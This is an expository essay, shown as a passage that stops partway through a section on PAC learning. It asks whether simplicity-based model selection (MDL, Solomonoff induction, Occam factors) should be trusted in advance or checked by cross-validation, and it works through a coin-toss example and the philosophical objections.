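# Should simplicity-based model selection be trusted a priori or validated empirically?

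## Two ways of choosing between models, and an example where they disagree

Model selection is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing among models of the same data. A biologist may wonder whether a straight line or a curve better describes a set of growth measurements. An engineer may ask how many past values of a signal help to predict the next one. The candidate models usually differ in complexity, and the more complex ones nearly always fit the data in hand more closely, so anyone choosing between them needs to weigh something else against fit.

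One way to choose between models is by simplicity. Minimum description length (MDL), a family of methods that Jorma Rissanen began in 1978, measures complexity in bits. Under MDL, the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the bits needed to describe the model itself. The other way is to hold back some of the data, fit each model to the rest, and choose the model that best predicts the held-out data.

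The two methods usually agree. When they don't, the choice depends on whether we should trust a preference for short descriptions before any test, or only after the chosen model has made good predictions. The question goes back at least to William of Ockham in the fourteenth century, and researchers still argue over it, as in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli et al., 2025). It also matters in AI alignment, where some approaches rely on simplicity to infer how the world works or what people want, and may have no data left over for testing.

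### Why the best fit is not enough

In this literature, a "model" is usually a family of precise hypotheses. The set of all straight lines is one model, and the set of all third-degree polynomials is another. The line y = 2x + 1 is a single hypothesis in the first model. Fitting a model means finding the hypothesis in it that best matches the data.

A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points with different x-values. Choosing the curve with the smallest error therefore means choosing one that passes through every point and fits the noise, which statisticians call overfitting. Grünwald (2004) explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that such a curve typically misses a second set of points from the same source by a wide margin.

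*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives the general reason. If a model's fit is the probability that its best member assigns to the data, adding members can raise the fit but never lower it. With enough members, the model will contain one that assigns the data probability 1, whatever the data are. For a run of coin tosses, that member is the hypothesis that lists the tosses as they fell, which is useless for predicting the next toss.

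Comparing only models with the same number of adjustable parameters doesn't fully solve the problem. In psychology, Stevens' law (y = ax^b) and Fechner's law (y = a ln(x + b)) are rival accounts of how a physical quantity such as light intensity relates to its perceived strength, and each has two parameters. In an experiment that Grünwald reports, researchers generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law, with noise, and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law still fitted better in 67 percent of the trials, because it can produce more varied curves and so fits more of the noise.

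### Measuring simplicity in bits

A code assigns a string of bits to every possible message. The useful codes here have no codeword that is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split a string of bits into codewords in only one way. Hansen and Yu give an example in *Model Selection and the Principle of Minimum Description Length*. Suppose the symbol a has probability 1/2, b and c have probability 1/4 each, and their codewords are 0, 10 and 11. The string 0001110 can then only mean aaacb.

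The codewords have lengths 1, 2 and 2, which are the values of −log2 p for the three probabilities. In general, a probability p corresponds to a code length of −log2 p bits, give or take rounding. A set of codeword lengths L(x) is possible only if the sum of 2^−L(x) over all messages is at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so short codewords are limited in the same way that probability is. Every probability distribution yields a code, and every such code yields a distribution. As Hansen and Yu stress, using the code doesn't require believing that the distribution produced the data.

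The limited supply of short codewords also makes compression informative. If a code is fixed before a fair coin is tossed, the chance that it shortens the sequence of tosses by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million. The code must be fixed beforehand because anyone who has seen the tosses can write a code that gives that sequence the codeword "1".

Rissanen's original method describes the data in two parts. For each hypothesis H, add up

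L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D with its help. Then pick the H with the smallest total. If H is a polynomial, the first part lists its coefficients to some precision and the second lists the gaps between curve and points. A wiggly curve makes the first part long and the second short, and a flat line does the reverse. The second part has a natural definition, −log2 P(D|H). The first part depends on which code one picks for hypotheses, and much of the later dispute is about that pick.

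For a model with numerical parameters there is a standard answer. An estimate from n observations is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so there is no point in writing it down more finely than that. A grid with that spacing has on the order of √n values, and naming one of them takes about log2 √n, or (1/2) log2 n, bits. With k parameters the total description length becomes

−log2 P(D | best-fitting parameters) + (k/2) log2 n.

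Gideon Schwarz reached the same formula in 1978, the year of Rissanen's first paper, by approximating a Bayesian calculation. It became known as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The approximation is meant for large samples and leaves out terms that do not grow with n, which Grünwald warns can matter a good deal. BIC also gives Stevens' law and Fechner's law the same penalty, because it only counts their parameters.

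A second way to get a code length avoids stating the parameters at all. Spread a prior probability over their possible values, average the probability of the data over that prior, and take −log2 of the result. Bayesians call the averaged probability the marginal likelihood, or the evidence. With the same prior, this code is never longer than the two-part one, because an average over all hypotheses includes the contribution of the best one. (A later version of the theory, refined MDL, picks its code for good performance in the worst case instead.)

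The most general code for hypotheses is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen universal computer. A one-line program can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times, but a sequence of 10,000 fair coin tosses, which is just as long, almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Kolmogorov complexity is impractical for everyday statistics because no procedure can compute it for every object, and because switching to another programming language can change the lengths by up to a constant. That change is negligible for very long data, but for short data it can alter which hypothesis counts as simplest.

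A simplicity prior turns code lengths into beliefs by giving each hypothesis a probability, before any data, that falls as its description grows, typically 2^−L(H). Ten extra bits then make a hypothesis's prior probability 1,024 times lower. Ray Solomonoff built a theory of induction on a prior of this kind over computer programs. Minimising L(H) + L(D|H) is the same as maximising 2^−L(H) × P(D|H), which a Bayesian with that prior would do to find the most probable single hypothesis. So someone who treats L(H) only as a code length will choose the same hypothesis as someone who treats it as a belief about the world.

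### Measuring prediction

Held-out data are data that the modeller uses only for testing a model, not for fitting it. Probabilistic predictions are usually scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A forecast of 80 percent for rain has a log loss of 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 bits if it stays dry. Lower is better, and a forecast that gave the actual outcome zero probability has an infinite loss.

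A single split into fitting data and test data wastes some of the data, and the result depends on where the split falls. Cross-validation uses many different splits, so that every observation is in the test set at some point. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model to all the observations but one, scores its prediction for the one left out, and repeats this for every observation. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) points out that the method assumes conclusions drawn from part of the data are close to those drawn from all of it. That is reasonable when 99 tosses stand in for 100, but it can fail when the data are sparse and the priors vague.

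Prequential scoring (the name blends "predictive" and "sequential") goes through the data in order, predicts each observation from the earlier ones only, and adds up the losses. To predict toss 3, leave-one-out uses the other 99 tosses, while prequential scoring uses only tosses 1 and 2. Its early predictions therefore rest on very little data. If the first two tosses are tails and the forecast is the observed frequency, heads gets probability zero, and a head on the third toss makes the loss infinite. Laplace's remedy was to add one head and one tail to the observed counts.

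### A hundred tosses, sixty heads

Suppose a coin lands heads in 60 of 100 tosses, and we want to compare a model in which the coin is fair with one in which it has some fixed but unknown probability of heads. Specifying either model takes one bit, so that bit doesn't affect the comparison.

Under the fair coin every sequence of 100 tosses has probability 2^−100, so the data cost exactly 100 bits.

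Under the other model, the best-fitting bias is 0.6. Each head then takes −log2 0.6 = 0.737 bits to encode and each tail takes −log2 0.4 = 1.322 bits, so 60 heads and 40 tails take 97.1 bits. The biased coin therefore fits better by 2.9 bits. It would fit better for any result except exactly 50 heads. But the two-part code must also state the bias, which takes another (1/2) log2 100 = 3.3 bits and brings the total to 100.4.

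Averaging over a uniform prior on the bias gives almost the same answer. The averaged probability of the sequence is 1/(101 × N), where N is the number of ways to arrange 60 heads among 100 tosses. Its −log2 is 6.66 + 93.47, or 100.1 bits. The fair coin has the shorter description by either calculation.

Cross-validation leaves out one toss at a time and tests how well a model fitted to the other 99 predicts it. When the missing toss is a head, the other 99 contain 59 heads, so the fitted model gives heads a probability of 59/99 and the loss is 0.747 bits. When it is a tail, the others contain 39 tails and the loss is 1.344 bits. The total is 60 × 0.747 + 40 × 1.344 = 98.6 bits. The fair-coin model has no parameter to refit, so its total loss is still 100 bits. Cross-validation therefore favours the biased coin by 1.4 bits.

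At 55 heads both methods keep the fair coin, and at 65 both drop it. All figures are in bits:

| Heads in 100 tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias, two-part code | Unknown bias, averaged | Unknown bias, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 100 | 102.6 | 102.3 | 100.7 |
| 60 | 100 | 100.4 | 100.1 | 98.6 |
| 65 | 100 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 94.9 |

The two methods disagree at 58, 59 and 60 heads (and 40, 41 and 42) because they penalize the extra parameter differently. Leave-one-out adds about 1.5 bits to the best fit, and the two-part code adds 3.3. The gap widens with more data, because the leave-one-out penalty stays near 1.5 bits while the two-part code's penalty, (1/2) log2 n, reaches 6.6 bits at 10,000 tosses. Leave-one-out measures how well the model predicts once it has 99 tosses to learn from, whereas the description length also includes the extra bits used while learning the bias from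 nothing. Prequential scoring with Laplace's rule includes those bits too, and its total always equals that of the averaged code, which here is 100.1 bits.

Neither verdict at 60 heads is strong. Starting from even odds, the averaged code gives the fair coin a probability of only 52 percent. That result also depends on the uniform prior. Someone who was sure beforehand that the bias lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and spread the prior evenly over that range, would get about 98.8 bits for the unknown bias and would choose it. *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018), a defence of cross-validation by statisticians who use it, concedes that the method is a bad way to select a model when the candidates differ little. It adds that where one model contains the other, as the unknown bias contains the fair coin, the larger model's predictions converge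 on the smaller one's whenever the smaller one is right.

If the coin is fair, leave-one-out wrongly classifies it as biased in about 13 percent of such experiments, and the description length does so in 3.5 percent. If heads has probability 0.6, leave-one-out detects the bias about 70 percent of the time and the description length only about 46 percent. Predicting with 0.5 when the true probability is 0.6, or the reverse, adds about 0.029 bits of loss per later toss on average. Since the two mistakes are almost equally bad, which rule does better depends on how common fair coins are compared with biased ones, and the hundred tosses contain no information about that.

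### Three claims inside "trust simplicity"

People who recommend simple models may mean different things. The popular claim is that simpler models are more often true. *Elegant Science* gives this as the usual reading of Occam's razor, but notes that Ockham's own maxim only told people not to multiply entities beyond necessity. It also quotes Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who thought the razor a dangerous tool in biology because evolution has no foresight and often produces inelegant solutions.

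A claim about prediction holds instead that simpler models forecast new data better, whether or not they are true. In the coin example, a false model can be the best predictor available when data are limited. No physical coin is fair to the last decimal place, so the fair-coin model is almost certainly false. Yet suppose the real probability of heads is 0.51. Predicting with 0.5 then loses about 0.0003 bits per toss compared with knowing the real probability, while predicting with a frequency estimated from 100 tosses loses about 0.007 on average, some 25 times as much. The real probability has to exceed roughly 0.55 before the estimate predicts better on average. With 10,000 tosses, that threshold drops to about 0.505, so the estimate becomes the better predictor for the 0.51 coin.

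That dependence on the amount of data leads to the claim that preferring simple models is a good strategy whether or not the world is simple, because it guards against overfitting when data are scarce and allows the chosen model to become more complex as data accumulate. Crick's warning counts directly against the claim about truth in biology, but not against this claim about strategy. A demonstration that the strategy picks bad models even with plenty of data would count against it.

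There are four positions on these claims. Defenders of a Solomonoff-style simplicity prior accept the claim about truth, or at least hold that a reasoner should believe shorter hypotheses more strongly before seeing any data. Rissanen and Grünwald defend the claim about strategy, and Grünwald explicitly rejects the idea that MDL assumes simple models are more likely to be true. Advocates of held-out testing accept none of the three claims in advance. They test whether the simpler model predicts better in each case, and with 60 heads in 100 tosses, it does worse on the test. The fourth position uses the prequential total to defend the claim about prediction. If a description length is already a sum of losses from predicting each toss before seeing it, then choosing the shortest description means choosing by predictive performance.

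## The case for a simplicity prior held before any data

Two main arguments support holding a simplicity prior. The first is that a predictor with such a prior is guaranteed to do almost as well, on any sequence of observations, as the best computable rule for predicting that sequence. In the second, a simple theory and a complex one start with even odds, and the simple theory becomes more probable when both fit the data. The mathematics in both arguments is correct, but there is dispute about how much of the result is due to simplicity.

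### The universal mixture

Ray Solomonoff published the first argument in 1964. Marcus Hutter and Samuel Rathmanner, among others, later defended it as an answer to the problem of induction, the question of why we should use past observations to predict future ones. Solomonoff represents all data as a string of bits that arrive one at a time. A hypothesis is any computable rule that assigns a probability to each possible value of the next bit, based on the bits so far. Multiplying the probabilities that hypothesis i assigns to the successive bits of a string x gives P_i(x), the probability of the whole string under that hypothesis.

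Solomonoff's predictor doesn't choose one hypothesis. It gives each hypothesis i a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and takes the weighted average

M(x) = w(1)P_1(x) + w(2)P_2(x) + …

A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis i the weight w(i) = 2^−L(i), where L(i) is the length in bits of the shortest program for i. M(x) is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to a string x. The predicted probability of a given next bit is M of the string with that bit added, divided by M of the string so far. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which hypotheses that predicted well gain weight.

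Since the probabilities of successive bits multiply, a predictor's total log loss on x is −log2 of the probability it gives to x as a whole. The guarantee then takes two lines to prove:

M(x) ≥ w(i)P_i(x), because no term in the sum is negative

−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 P_i(x) − log2 w(i)

So on every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds hypothesis i's by at most −log2 w(i), which is L(i) bits under the simplicity prior.

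Suppose a 1,000-bit program predicts the data perfectly. Its loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence runs. Whenever the mixture gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the data knowing how the predictor works. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) compares this with an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does. Solomonoff proved a stronger result in 1978 for data produced by a computable random process. In that case, the mixture's forecasts converge on the true probabilities with probability one.

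### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, which in this theory corresponds to a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other. The invariance theorem is the standard reply to worries about this dependence. Machine A can run programs for machine B if it first reads an emulator, a program that translates B's instructions. If the emulator takes c bits, the shortest description of any object is at most c bits longer on A than on B, where c depends on the two machines but not on the object. The probabilities that two such mixtures give to the same string therefore differ by at most a constant factor.

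But the constant in the invariance theorem can be arbitrarily large. Suppose we have an ordinary universal machine and a record of a million coin tosses. We can build a second machine that prints the record if its input begins with 0 and, if the input begins with 1, runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, because it can run any program the ordinary machine can. On it, the record has a one-bit description, and every other string's shortest description is at most one bit longer than on the ordinary machine. The theorem holds for this pair with a constant of about a million bits.

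Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two machines and then let the data grow, the difference in description length per bit of data shrinks to zero, but if we fix the data and then pick the machines, the difference can be arbitrarily large. Anyone with an actual data set is in the second situation. Even with a modest constant of 100 bits, two machines can assign the same data probabilities that differ by a factor of about 10^30.

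The choice of programming language affects even basic predictions. After ten zeros, most people expect another zero, and in a familiar language "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then print 1 forever". Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the second program is shorter on some machines, which he calls "gruesome" after Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". Things are grue if they are green up to some time t and blue afterwards. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, notes that the same problem can arise before the data reach the computer, because an instrument that records grue and its opposite, bleen, will turn an unbroken run of green emeralds into a sequence that changes at t.

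Solomonoff spent a long time looking for an objective way to choose the machine, but later accepted the choice as subjective and as a way to put prior information into the theory. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines as those that other machines emulate most easily. He concluded that neither his approach nor any similar one could entirely remove the dependence on the choice of machine.

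Defenders can reasonably reply that the disagreement is temporary, because any two of Solomonoff's priors converge on the same forecasts, with probability one, as data accumulate. Neth grants this for the sake of argument, but it is little help to someone with only ten observations. The convergence result also concerns the full mixture over all computable hypotheses, which nobody can compute.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

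In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. He showed that no computable predictor can eventually pick up every computable pattern.

For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it has a log loss of at least one bit at every step. Each bit of the sequence is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise, so the predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above one half. The sequence is computable because a program can run the predictor and apply this rule, and that program predicts the sequence with no loss.

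Laplace's rule, which adds one head and one tail to the observed counts, shows how this works. Before the first toss it gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the recipe starts with tails. The rule then gives heads 1/3, so heads comes next. That brings the forecast back to 1/2, and tails follows. The sequence alternates between tails and heads forever, an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never detects.

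A better predictor would learn to predict alternation, but it would have a diagonal sequence of its own. Solomonoff's mixture stays within a constant of every computable predictor, so it can't be computable. The obstacle is that no program can list exactly the hypotheses that always give a probability, because no program can determine in every case whether another program will finish.

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, found a way around that obstacle around 1970. He admitted programs that may at some point stop producing output, and a program can list every member of this larger class. The probabilities of the next bit being 0 and being 1 may then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that no further bit arrives. The mixture over this class also belongs to it. The mixture is semi-computable, meaning that a program can approximate M(x) from below by running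 more and more candidates and adding up the weight of those that print x. The estimate never falls, but nobody can tell how close it is to M(x).

This doesn't escape Putnam's argument, because a forecast is one value of M divided by another, and rising estimates of both don't give a rising estimate of the ratio. Sterkenburg proves directly that the forecasts are not semi-computable. If they were, we could feed the predictor 1s until the rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passed one half, which must happen because the predictor eventually learns the sequence of all 1s. We could then feed it a 0, return to 1s until the estimate passed one half again, feed it another 0, and so on. This would produce a computable sequence on which the predictor goes wrong infinitely often, which the two-line bound rules out.

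The forecasts do have the weaker property that a program can produce estimates of them that eventually settle on the right value, though the estimates may move up or down on the way. If we count every predictor with this property as a possible method, Putnam's original argument applies again to this wider class. It also applies in practice, because anyone who uses the estimates has to stop refining them at some point and issue a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and has a diagonal sequence.

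### Whether the guarantee depends on simplicity

Suppose we could compute the mixture. The two-line proof would still require only that each weight w(i) be positive, so it would hold even if we swapped the weight of the shortest program with that of a billion-bit program. The proof relies on a property called dominance, which means that, for each hypothesis, the mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it.

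Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, built this into an objection to the whole case. The argument he found in many writings on the subject is that Solomonoff's predictors favour compressible data and are reliable, so a preference for simplicity is reliable. He tested it with a theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter. One way to build a Solomonoff predictor is to feed random bits to a universal machine and see how often each string comes out. The theorem shows that the predictors built this way, over all universal machines, are exactly the Bayesian mixtures that give every hypothesis in Levin's class a positive weight, where the weights must be semi-computable. Choosing a machine is therefore the same as choosing the weights.

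That translation makes the argument much less impressive. The predictors are built on the assumption that the data come from some hypothesis in Levin's class, and they are reliable if that assumption holds. Any Bayesian mixture over a countable class of hypotheses is likewise reliable if the data come from its own class, whether or not its weights favour simple hypotheses.

In 2016 Sterkenburg saw more promise in treating computability as a limit on us. If we can only ever use computable methods, a predictor that matches all of them is the best we could hope for. In his 2026 chapter he works through this idea and rejects it, because the diagonal arguments show that the universal predictor isn't among the methods we can use. He also gives another reason to doubt the link with simplicity. The same class of predictors results if the random input bits come from a biased coin, and a program's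 probability then depends on which bits it contains as well as on its length.

One argument for a simplicity prior is that infinitely many positive weights can add up to 1 only if they eventually shrink, so every prior over programs must favour short ones in some sense. A reader makes roughly this point in the comments under *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, a blog post discussed below. It is true, but it only constrains the weights far down the list of programs, so a prior can still rank any finite set of rival theories in any order.

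A better defence is that the weights determine the size of the bound. If a hypothesis has weight 2^−20, the mixture's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most 20 bits, but with a weight of 2^−1,000 the excess may reach 1,000 bits. Favouring short programs therefore helps if the best hypotheses tend to be short in the chosen language, which is an empirical assumption that the proof doesn't establish. The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning lead to a similar conclusion about learning methods in general.

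### Neth's dilemma

Defenders appeal to convergence to answer the problem of language, and to approximation to answer the problem of incomputability. For example, one can put a time limit on the search for short programs and raise the limit as computers improve. Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" for practical methods to approach. Neth argues that the two answers are incompatible.

The convergence theorem requires two priors to give probability zero to the same events, as Solomonoff's priors do. But every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, namely its own diagonal sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. Suppose one prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss, so that an endless run of zeros has probability zero, and another gives that run positive probability. After a thousand zeros, the second prior makes another zero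 nearly certain, while the first still gives it probability one half, and further zeros will never make the two converge. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have proved a general result: if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement.

A defender could require all approximations to rule out the same computable patterns in advance. The approximations would then converge, but the purpose of the theory was to avoid such assumptions. A referee of Neth's paper suggested instead that the incomputable prior represents one's real beliefs and the approximation is just a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that a brain or a machine could have incomputable beliefs.

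The dilemma concerns what anyone can guarantee, and two sensible approximations may still agree in practice. If both give positive weight to the process that produces the data, both will converge on it, and the two-line bound holds for any list of hypotheses, however short. But no computable prior can offer a complete list. The advice to approximate Solomonoff is also weaker than it sounds, since Sterkenburg shows that every computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of machine.

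### Even odds between theories

The second main argument for simplicity does not depend on a universal machine. David MacKay, and William Jefferys with James Berger, made it well known in the early 1990s. A flexible theory is compatible with many possible data sets, so it must spread its probability thinly over all of them. A rigid theory concentrates its probability on a few. If the observed data are among those few, the rigid theory assigned them more probability, so its odds relative to the flexible theory rise, even if the two started with equal prior odds. Statisticians call the size of this increase the Occam factor.

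In the example of the hundred coin tosses, the unknown-bias model with a uniform prior on the bias gives every number of heads from 0 to 100 the same probability, 1/101. The fair coin gives exactly 50 heads a probability of 8 percent. A result of 50 heads therefore favours the fair coin by about 8 to 1, even though the other model includes the fair coin as a special case. That advantage almost disappears at 60 heads, and at 65 the odds are 11 to 1 against the fair coin. The penalty for complexity comes from averaging over the possible biases and was not added separately.

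Kelly reduces the argument to arithmetic in order to attack it. Suppose a simple theory can be true in only one way and a complex theory in k ways. Give each theory a probability of one half, so that each version of the complex theory gets 1/(2k). If the data rule out everything except the simple theory and one version of the complex one, the simple theory is favored by k to 1. But we could just as well have given all k + 1 specific possibilities the same probability, in which case the two survivors would be equally probable and the Occam factor would disappear. Similarly, giving "blue" and "not blue" equal probability puts red and yellow at a disadvantage if those are the only alternatives, because each gets half as much probability as blue. In Kelly's view, no prior is neutral, so choosing one means choosing a bias.

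*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* argues for a prior with two levels. The prior first gives equal probability to theories that differ about what fundamentally exists. It then divides each theory's share among its specific versions, such as the possible planetary orbits within Ptolemy's astronomy. Each version of a simple theory gets a larger share because a simple theory has fewer versions. The post's reason for preferring this to counting the bits in a program is that people who value simplicity care about what exists according to a theory, not about the syntax used to write it down.

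The proposal assumes that there is a privileged way to count theories but, as conceded in the post, it is unclear what that would be. Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's could be two theories, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. If there is one other theory, each of the two gets a third of the probability when we count them separately and a quarter when we count them together, so their odds against the other theory change only by a factor of two. Kelly's regrouping is much more damaging because it removes the whole factor of k. The proposal therefore depends on its reason for treating theories, rather than their versions, equally.

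### Even odds between programs

Other defenders apply the same idea of indifference to programs. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* assumes that our world is the output of a universal machine running a random program, with each bit of the program chosen by a fair coin. A given program of L bits comes up with probability 2^−L, so hypotheses with short programs get more weight without any separate rule in their favour. Lang adds up the probabilities of all the programs that lead to the same hypothesis, so a hypothesis with many long programs can also get a high weight.

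Indifference about programs is a stronger assumption than it may look, because everything we can learn depends on it. If we spread probability evenly over histories of the world instead, we can learn nothing about the future from the past. Lang also concedes that his weights for hypotheses depend on the machine more heavily than the usual weights do, because changing the machine can alter them by more than any constant factor. He regards the theory as a useful model but doubts that it describes where our world came from.

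The most ambitious defence is Leuenberger's *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor; Upgrading Theoretical Physicists' Methodology* (2025). Leuenberger accepts that Sterkenburg has refuted the argument from convergence. His own argument seems to give simple models no advantage, because it considers only programs of some very large length n that reproduce the past observations and gives each one vote on what comes next. He concludes that the prediction of the simplest models gets the most votes.

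Simpler outputs are printed by more programs of a given length. Let K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, be the length of the shortest program that prints x. To get a program of length n that prints x, take that shortest program, add a short instruction that fixes the total length at n, and fill the remaining space with arbitrary bits that don't affect the output. The instruction takes about K(n) bits, which leaves n − K(x) − K(n) bits free, so there are about 2^(n − K(x) − K(n)) such programs. A harder proof shows that the total number of programs of length n that print x can exceed this by at most a constant factor, provided that n itself contains no hidden information about x. So if the shortest program that prints the past followed by a is 30 bits shorter than the shortest one that prints the past followed by b, then roughly 2^30, or a billion, times as many programs predict a as predict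 b.

Leuenberger makes five assumptions: scientific models must be reproducible; any step-by-step procedure can run as a computer program; nothing else restricts what counts as a model; common sense recognises the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that works entirely by substitution, as extremely simple; and science should be impartial. He defends using such a bare language by arguing that one with a large library of ready-made routines could hide a complicated model behind a short name. He doesn't need to assume that the universe itself is computable.

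The counting argument depends almost entirely on the assumption of impartiality, which gives one vote to each program rather than to each hypothesis. The votes the argument guarantees to hypothesis a all come from a single short program with different filler at the end. If we counted that program once, as Kelly's objection suggests we might, its advantage would vanish.

The billion-to-one figure relies on impartiality a second time. The vote ratio is correct only up to a constant factor, and Leuenberger estimates that the constants involved may run to hundreds of bits, enough to outweigh a difference of 30 bits. He removes them by assuming that the unknown error has the same probability distribution for both predictions, so that it cancels on average. Even if that assumption holds, the theorem only describes what most long programs predict and gives no reason to expect those predictions to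 come true.

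## The case for simplicity as a strategy rather than a belief about the world

Jorma Rissanen thought statisticians should stop looking for a true hypothesis, so he did not want to give shorter hypotheses more belief, which defenders of a simplicity prior try to justify. Most statistical methods assume that some probability distribution in a given family produced the data, and then try to identify it. In a passage that Grünwald quotes, Rissanen calls deductions from such an assumption "entertaining but quite irrelevant" to learning useful properties of the data.

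For Rissanen, a model is a language for describing data, and the better of two models gives the shorter description. Noise is whatever the model can't compress. Calling an experiment noisy therefore means only that the current model leaves many bits unexplained, and another model might leave fewer.

Many models are useful even though nobody believes they are true. Grünwald mentions naive Bayes spam filters, which treat the words in a message as if they occurred independently. He still expects a good method to eventually find the distribution that produced the data if it is among the candidates, and he would distrust a method that failed this test. But he treats the test as a sanity check and doesn't design methods around it.

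He uses this view to answer a question from the machine-learning researcher G. Webb: "What good are simple models of a complex world?" He answers that choosing simple models when data are scarce is a strategy, so it can be clever or stupid but not true or false. It can be clever even if the world is very complex.

### Fitting polynomials to an exponential curve

Grünwald's example is a set of points scattered around the curve y = exp(x), for x between −1 and 1. No polynomial equals exp(x), so if we only consider polynomials, every candidate is false. But polynomials of high enough degree can get as close to the curve as we like.

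Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the x-values are evenly spaced across the interval, and each extra coefficient adds (1/2) log2 n bits to the description of the model. On average, a squared term then shortens the total description once there are about 20 points. A cubed term does so at about 2,400 points and a fourth-power term at about 260,000. MDL therefore selects a straight line or a parabola for small samples and higher-degree polynomials as the data accumulate. With high probability, the largest gap between the selected polynomial and exp(x) shrinks to zero.

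The strategy is cautious in this example. From about 350 points, a cubic predicts better on average than a parabola, because the error from estimating one more coefficient is smaller than the error from leaving the term out. Between 350 and 2,400 points, MDL with this penalty will still tend to pick the parabola, which predicts slightly worse. That is far better than fitting a very high-degree polynomial to a small sample, which can produce wild predictions.

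Grünwald gives another reason to start simple. The best-fitting parabola usually has about the same error on new points as on the points used to fit it, so if a parabola is a bad model, we can see that from the points we already have. A curve that overfits has much lower error on those points than on new ones, so it can look like a good model when it isn't.

He admits that this contrast is rough, but it becomes a theorem if we measure complexity as MDL does, score predictions by log loss, and assume that one of the distributions in the model generated the data. Anyone can compute a description length without believing in a true model, but this proof that the strategy works assumes there is one. Grünwald and Roos acknowledge that MDL can do badly when every candidate model is false, and some of the comparisons described later include such cases.

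### Measuring complexity without a code for hypotheses

In two-part MDL, the length L(H) depends on which code we choose for hypotheses. Refined MDL avoids this problem by using a single code for the whole model.

Take two tosses of a coin with unknown bias. For each possible result, write down the probability given by the bias that fits it best. Two heads get probability 1, from a coin that always lands heads, and two tails also get 1. Heads-tails and tails-heads each get 1/4, from a fair coin. These four numbers add up to 2.5, so they aren't a probability distribution, but we can make them one by dividing each by 2.5. The result is the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution, and its code length for data D is

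−log2 P(D | best-fitting parameters) + log2 S

where S is the sum of the best-fit probabilities over all the data sets that could have occurred. The second term is the model's complexity, which here is log2 2.5, or 1.32 bits. A model that contains only the fair coin has S = 1 and a complexity of zero. A model with a separate hypothesis for each of the four results has S = 4 and a complexity of 2 bits, so it saves nothing over writing down the two tosses.

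The NML code length exceeds that of the best-fitting hypothesis by the same number of bits on every data set. Any other code gives some data set a lower probability than NML does, so its excess there is larger. NML therefore has the smallest worst-case excess.

For 100 tosses, S is about 13.2 and the complexity is 3.7 bits. If 60 are heads, the unknown-bias model needs 97.1 + 3.7 = 100.8 bits, so the fair-coin model still gives a shorter description, at 100 bits. Grünwald and Roos point out that for long sequences of tosses, NML is almost indistinguishable from averaging over the bias with the Jeffreys prior.

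This measure also separates Stevens' law from Fechner's law, which BIC can't do because each has two parameters. Stevens' law can fit more of the possible data sets closely, so its S is larger. If both laws fit the actual data equally well, refined MDL selects Fechner's. Rewriting the parameters of either law doesn't change S, because the set of possible curves stays the same.

In 2004 Grünwald wrote that refined MDL removes the arbitrary part of the older method, at least when there are finitely many well-behaved models. But for measurements that can take any value, S becomes an integral that is often infinite, even for a bell curve with an unknown mean. The comparison between Stevens and Fechner has the same problem unless we limit the parameters or the range of the data.

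Grünwald and Roos deal with this by multiplying the probability each hypothesis gives the data by a "luckiness function" before looking for the best fit. Data that fit parameter values with high luckiness get a shorter description, and other data get a longer one. A luckiness function isn't quite a prior, because it doesn't have to add up to 1 or express a belief. But the user still chooses it before seeing the data, and that choice can change which model the method selects.

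### A guarantee for short rules

Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth offered a different kind of support for simplicity in their 1987 paper *Occam's Razor*. Their result is part of the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant had introduced three years earlier. The result concerns rules that sort cases into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. A rule's error is the probability that it misclassifies a new case.

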